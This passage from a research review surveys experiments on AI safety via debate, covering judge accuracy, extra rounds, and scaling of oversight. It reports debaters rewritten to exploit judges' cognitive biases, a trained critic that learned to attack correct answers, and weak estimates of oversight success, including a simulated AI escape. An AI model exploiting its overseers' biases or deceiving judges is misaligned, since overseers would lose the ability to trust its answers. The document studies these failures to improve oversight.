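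| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and Gemma, a much smaller model, got significantly worse. Most of the models already had the relevant knowledge, so debate could add little. To imitate people with mistaken views, Carro and colleagues instructed the judges to hold a correct or an incorrect general belief. Debate then significantly raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3% to 60.1%) and GPT-4o (from 53.8% to 60.9%), but not of the other three large models. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. Some of this may be because the judges obeyed their instructions, more than because they failed to follow the arguments.

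Panels of model judges show the limits of majority voting. When copies of the same model discussed a debate, those in the minority tended to adopt the majority's view, and they gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones. Panels of different models didn't show this pattern, and those with seven members became more accurate through discussion. These mixed panels also had varied personas, so the study can't separate the effects of model and persona.

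Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. Model judges benefited in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where they couldn't know the story, but they were poor judges in other ways. Julian Michael said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the model judge in that experiment believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time.

### Debaters who exploit the judge

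All of these human error rates come from debaters who weren't trained against the people judging them. The closest test with people is by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They took four detective stories with known culprits and generated debates in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a particular bias:

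- **Anchoring:** giving too much weight to whatever comes first.
- **Verbosity:** preferring longer arguments.
- **Fallacy oversight:** failing to notice faulty logic.
- **Pro-jargon:** trusting technical or professional-sounding language.

Some rewrites favoured the true side and some the false side. Both debaters had to stick to facts in the story. The 369 participants each judged one debate, either original or rewritten, and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

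The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002). The effect for each bias was between 7 and 11 points, but none was significant by itself. If judges normally sided with the truth 60% of the time, a shift of this size would lower that to about 51% when only the liar used these tactics. The study doesn't show what happens when both sides use them, as both would after self-play, and four stories are a small sample.

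Liu and colleagues selected for manipulation that worked on language models, keeping a rewritten debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six models in the intended direction and moved none the other way. A debater trained on people's verdicts could find tactics that don't work on models, which this selection would miss. Khan and colleagues' human trials have the same limitation, because a model selected the debaters' speeches.

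No published study seems to have measured people's error rate as judges against debaters optimised to exploit those same people. Such measurements exist for artificial judges, from the search in the 2018 digit experiment and the training runs with language models.

The missing measurement matters because training changes which errors occur. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that when developers train AI systems to win human approval, the remaining errors are mostly those reviewers are least likely to catch. Judges who erred 16% of the time against students trying to lie convincingly could therefore err much more often against a system trained on thousands of verdicts.

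A direct test would be to train a dishonest debater against a capable honest opponent, using verdicts from one group of people, and then count the errors that a new group makes. At ten minutes per debate, 10,000 training verdicts would take people about 1,700 hours. Training on a model that predicts human verdicts would reduce that time, but the debater could learn to exploit mistakes that only the model makes, so people would still have to judge the final debates.

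## The judge's disadvantage and the number of rounds

In Theorem 1 the judge sees the whole question, never makes a mistake, and is limited only in computing power. Each extra turn lets it settle questions one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. Many judges in the language experiments were also at a disadvantage because they couldn't read the story the debaters were arguing about. To reproduce the theorem's setting, an experiment would need a judge who has all the material but still can't work out the answer alone. That judge's verdicts should improve as debates get longer, at least on questions that need long debates.

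### Knowing more and thinking better

Suppose the judge must decide whether a character in a hidden story was ever a pilot. Alice quotes a line in which he remembers flying a mail route, an automatic check confirms that the line is in the story, and the judge has the answer. Now suppose the judge must decide whether a short program sorts every list correctly. Quoting a line wouldn't settle this, because the judge already has the whole program. Bob can spare the judge a long search by naming a list on which the program fails, but the judge still has to follow the program through that list to see that Bob is right.

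A debate about a hidden text can succeed by retrieving information for the judge without helping the judge reason. Irving and colleagues used debaters who knew more than the judge as a substitute for debaters who could reason better than people, because the latter were hard to find in 2018.

*AI safety via debate* describes one debate in which the judge has all the information but reasons less well than the debaters. If the program AlphaZero recommends a move in Go, a much weaker player can see the whole board and still not know whether the move is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play the best reply, the first copy can answer it, and so on until the game ends and a novice can count the score. The debaters place stones instead of making arguments, though, and the rules of Go leave the novice little to get wrong.

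The substitution is partly justified, because the material behind a question can be too long for a judge to read. The 2018 paper mentions a ten-gigapixel image and the whole internet, and suggests that debaters reveal small parts of them. A judge without time to read everything is in a sense short of computing power, even if nothing is hidden. But the stories in these experiments are only several thousand words long, which a language model can easily read, and the judges would have done better with the story than with the debate. A judge who is short of computing power already has the story, so providing it would not help.

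### People with too little time to read

Two experiments from New York University were closer to the theorem's setting than the later hidden-text studies, because their judges could open the passage but had little time to read it. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for the correct or the wrong answer to questions about long passages, mostly science-fiction stories. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations. Then 194 online workers chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the passage and any arguments or quotations they were given.

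Some workers had only the passage, some also had the quotations, and some had the quotations and the arguments. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, accuracy was 68.0% with the passage alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments, so the arguments did not improve accuracy further.

A quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey mistrusted the arguments. Workers also slightly preferred longer arguments, and each extra quotation beside an answer made them about 4 percentage points more likely to choose it. Each writer had argued for one answer without rebutting the other side's case, and Parrish and colleagues suspected that this was why the arguments failed.

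Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They paid professional writers for a counter-argument to each of the earlier arguments. They chose the 16 best judges from 32 candidates and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. Judges could also abstain.

| What the judge had | Correct, first judgement | Correct, second judgement |
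|---|---|---|
| Passage and quotations | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Passage, quotations and arguments, with counter-arguments added for the second judgement | 72.8% | 72.2% |

None of the differences between these conditions was statistically significant. When Parrish and colleagues changed the payments so that judges gained by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, arguments still made no difference.

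Both experiments gave the comparison group the quotations that the writers had picked, so they measured only what the arguments added. Khan and colleagues later similarly found that model judges did better with the quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments. The experiments don't show that arguments are useless in general, because the writers weren't searching for the argument most likely to convince a particular judge, and the second experiment had few judges. But the null results count against the idea that reading comprehension experiments show debate helping people to reason.

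### Nine tasks, some with nothing hidden

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, from Google DeepMind, gives the broadest comparison of the two handicaps. The researchers objected that earlier work had limited the judge artificially, whereas future AI systems will probably surpass people in mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge as well as in access to texts. They ran debates on 128 questions from each of nine sets. Three sets depended on an article that only the debaters could read. Five had no article and covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. The ninth combined text with images that everyone could see.

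Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters over three rounds and chose the most persuasive of four drafts for each speech. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models. The table compares each judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy when it answered alone, without the article.

| Judge | Hidden article | No article |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | debate no better | debate worse |
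| GPT-3.5 | debate better | debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | debate better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | debate better | debate worse |

Debate beat consultancy on both kinds of task, but consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. On the questions with images, debate was not significantly better than the judge alone (p = 0.11).

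Every judge except the weakest gained when there was an article to retrieve from. Without one, the gain was small or absent. The middle two rows matter most, because Gemma may have been too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from. The paper suggests that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions, not to judge debates, so training judges might help. Asking the judges to reason step by step left accuracy unchanged or lower, perhaps because a weak judge's own reasoning replaced the debaters' better reasoning.

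Not all of the questions without an article test computing power, because some depend on facts that the judge may not know, such as an answer in graduate-level chemistry. The judge can't work out a missing fact by thinking longer, and has no verified quotation to consult if the debaters disagree about it. Arithmetic and logic problems test computing power more cleanly.

Every debater was more persuasive when it defended the correct answer, with or without an article. But on questions without an article, this advantage didn't clearly grow with the debater's skill, and more persuasive debaters hardly changed the judge's accuracy. The trend that Khan and colleagues found may therefore depend partly on hiding the story from the judge.

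A small replication on 100 grade-school mathematics questions had similar results. Seven models debated, with one turn each, before four judges. Judges did slightly better with debate than with consultancy, but not consistently better than when they answered alone, and they weren't more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. They also tended to favour debaters from related models, so a high persuasiveness rating didn't reliably indicate a better argument. Debate may have little room to help on simple word problems, because judges who need help may be unable to follow the solution.

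### When one debater picks its answer

The same study also looked at debates in which one debater argues for the answer it prefers and an opponent has to take the other side. This is closer to the 2018 proposal than assigning both answers. The team reused its existing debates and treated a debater as having chosen its side if the model gave that answer when asked directly. So the debater picked the answer it thought right, without considering which would win.

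Its preferred answer was correct on 88% of the questions with an article, 84% of those without, and 71% of those with images. In the matching version of consultancy, the judge mostly agreed with the consultant, whether the consultant was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at noticing wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

Debate didn't improve overall accuracy. Judges with an article were more accurate after consultancy than after debate. Without one, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, and the weaker judges did better with consultancy. This is partly arithmetic. If the model is right 84% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it is also right 84% of the time. If an opponent's arguments lead the judge to reject a tenth of the correct answers, accuracy falls by 8.4 points, and the judge has to catch more than half of the wrong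 answers to make up for it.

For training, however, a judge who always agrees is useless, because right and wrong answers get the same reward. The reward is informative only if the judge catches errors, so the authors count the result in debate's favour. They would like to try debates in which both sides choose their answers freely and may choose the same one.

### A judge who can see everything

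*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the clearest gains for a judge with nothing hidden from it. The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. A strong model, the proposer, writes an answer, and a copy of it, the critic, decides whether it agrees. Both then write two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model from the same family judges whether the answer is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

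The judge's score (*macro-F1*) is the average of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how well the judge identifies correct answers and one for how well it identifies wrong ones. If 60 of 100 answers are correct and the judge approves all 100, it is right 60% of the time but scores only 0.375 because it didn't find any wrong answers. In the table, a gain of one point means 0.01 on this scale. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict, according to a review of the transcripts.

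| Debater and judge | Task | Each solves alone | Gain from debate (95% interval) | Judge checks: no critic, then critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 74%, 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100%, 100% |
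| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | programming | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | programming | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped three pairings and had no measurable effect on two. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. Adding a second consultant didn't produce the same gain in the two Qwen pairings where it was tested, so extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement.

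The judge's original instructions told it to distrust the proposer's defence and to verify everything, which lowered its score when it had no critic. With simpler instructions, the first pairing's gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, so Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the safer estimate. They didn't repeat the puzzle runs with the simpler instructions. Measured by plain accuracy, the gains for the three successful pairings ranged from 7.6 to 10.9 points.

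They attribute the split to two conditions. The critic has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who reads only the answer, and the judge has to treat the critic's statements as claims to check. In the two failed pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's view instead of testing it. Every debater, including those in the failed pairings, was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that ability alone isn't enough.

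With only five pairings, this is a hypothesis. The two conditions also failed together, so the experiment can't show whether both are necessary. A test that replaced the first pairing's judge with a model as strong as the debaters supports the first condition. With the new judge, the score without a critic rose from 0.692 to 0.805, but the score with a critic barely changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. The gain from debate therefore shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. One would expect a stronger judge to gain less if debate makes up for a lack of computing power.

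In the successful pairings, however, the judge may mostly have been adopting the opinion of the critic, which was a better classifier. The judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's own. A further analysis in June 2026 found that one measure of the Qwen judge's success fell from 0.875 to 0.466 when the critic was wrong, although those questions were probably harder too. Adopting the critic's opinion works if the critic is honest, and nobody had rewarded this one for winning. Kenton and colleagues did reward the critic they trained in 2026 for winning, and it learned to attack correct answers as well. In the theorem, Bob's honesty doesn't matter, because the judge checks the last claim itself.

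The June work added mathematics, where the measured benefit of debate depended on the baseline. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after a debate, compared with 0.682 after the proposer's one-sided defence and 0.750 after reading the answer with no speeches. For this pairing, the opponent only undid the harm from the proposer's defence. The larger Qwen pairing did gain from a critic on mathematics, even compared with a judge who read the answer alone (0.690 against 0.641).

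### A wider gap in ability

The pairings above provide little evidence about judges much weaker than the debaters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability widens. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better, as a rough measure of general ability. They had models of many strengths play four oversight games and rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent. In debate, the judge is the overseer and reads three rounds between two models that defend opposite answers.

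In the main debate test by Engels and colleagues, which used questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, the judge's rating rose with its general ability while the debaters' rating stayed flat. Two other sets of questions gave similar results, and on a fourth, both roles' ratings were mostly flat. The researchers found this promising because it suggests that a capable judge can compete with more persuasive debaters. But a more capable judge would also answer more of these questions correctly without a debate, and the ratings don't separate the two effects.

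"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" uses its fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseer were 400 Elo points weaker in general ability than the system it oversees. In chess, a player with a 400-point lead wins about 91% of the time. The calculation allows for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. The estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape by an AI system.

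Debate has by far the highest estimated success rate of the four games, but a judge who picks a side at random succeeds half the time, as Engels and colleagues point out. In the other three games, random play almost never wins. The estimate for debate at this gap is therefore only 1.7 points above guessing, and it approaches 50% as the gap widens. It is also extrapolated from prompted models, with debaters that weren't trained to deceive, and it assumes that the straight-line trends continue.

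### Comparing the findings on extra rounds

The theorem predicts that turns matter. Four experiments varied their number without training or selecting the debaters' answers to suit the longer game:

| Experiment | What changed | Could the judge see everything? | Effect on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | counter-arguments added | yes, for up to five minutes | 72.8% correct before, 72.2% after |
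| *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* | three rounds cut to one | in six of the nine tasks | no significant change |
| Arnesen and colleagues | separate debaters trained for one turn and for two | no | equally accurate |
| Elasky and colleagues | all speeches after the critic's first opinion removed | yes | no measurable change |

In the last experiment, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases on the successful pairings. A single critique provided the whole benefit with fewer speeches. The third experiment did train its debaters, but on assigned answers, so the extra turn could not affect which answer a debater gave.

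Extra turns did help in two experiments. Arcadia Alignment found that a rebuttal led to better solutions on programming problems and puzzles, though worse ones on formal proofs. In Google DeepMind's 2026 training runs, a rebuttal helped when the judge was weak. Both experiments optimised the proposer against the game and measured the quality of its answers, whereas the four in the table measured verdicts on debates whose answers were already fixed. Perhaps an extra turn matters mainly because it affects which answers the proposer chooses to submit, which fits the 2018 argument that a debater should choose an answer it can defend. The evidence for this is weak, since the two experiments had mixed results and neither tested more than one rebuttal.

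### What kind of question the debates asked

An extra turn in a debate can help only if answering the question requires one. A fixed-size benchmark doesn't belong to a complexity class, but its questions still have a recognisable form.

Many questions about stories have the form of NP problems, in that one passage supports the answer and anyone who sees the passage can check it. Some also need a reply. In an example from Parrish and colleagues, one writer claims that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The opponent could refute this by quoting one line that mentions them, and the debate would need no further turn.

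Programs follow the same pattern. A program is correct if it gives the right output for every input, so one counterexample is enough to reject it. When a proposer offers a program and a critic looks for an input on which it fails, they are debating whether some program works for every input, which is a question of the two-turn form, Σ₂P. One critique can be enough to decide whether the program is correct, and that may be why later speeches added nothing. More turns would help if the two sides disagreed about the right output for the critic's input.

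The other tasks need even less alternation. In the ARC puzzles, anyone can check whether a proposed rule reproduces the example grids. A written solution to a mathematics problem is a list of steps to check, and a computer can check a formal proof without any debate. The pixel games had up to six alternating moves, but these were a feature of the game, since whether a picture shows a 5 or an 8 doesn't depend on what either player would reply.

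A long sequence of turns doesn't by itself make a question hard. Engels and colleagues tested their rating method on a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because any reply leaves a count between 17 and 20. The same reasoning applies to 11, 6 and 1. A judge who knows this can name the winner from the remainder when the count is divided by five, and doesn't need a debate.

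None of these language experiments used questions that needed several alternations in the theorem's sense, so the lack of improvement from extra rounds doesn't contradict the theorem, and the successes with one critique don't support its distinctive claim about longer debates.

Formulas like the one with x, y and z would provide a direct test. The judge could see the whole formula, and for small formulas a computer could supply perfect play, which would remove doubt about the debaters' skill. The theory also predicts that extra rounds would make almost no difference until few enough combinations remained for the judge to check, and then a large difference. With 60 variables, a debate that stops after 20 turns leaves 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion, for a judge who checks by brute force. After 50 turns 1,024 remain, and after 60 there is only one. An experiment that compares one round with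 two or three could easily miss this effect.
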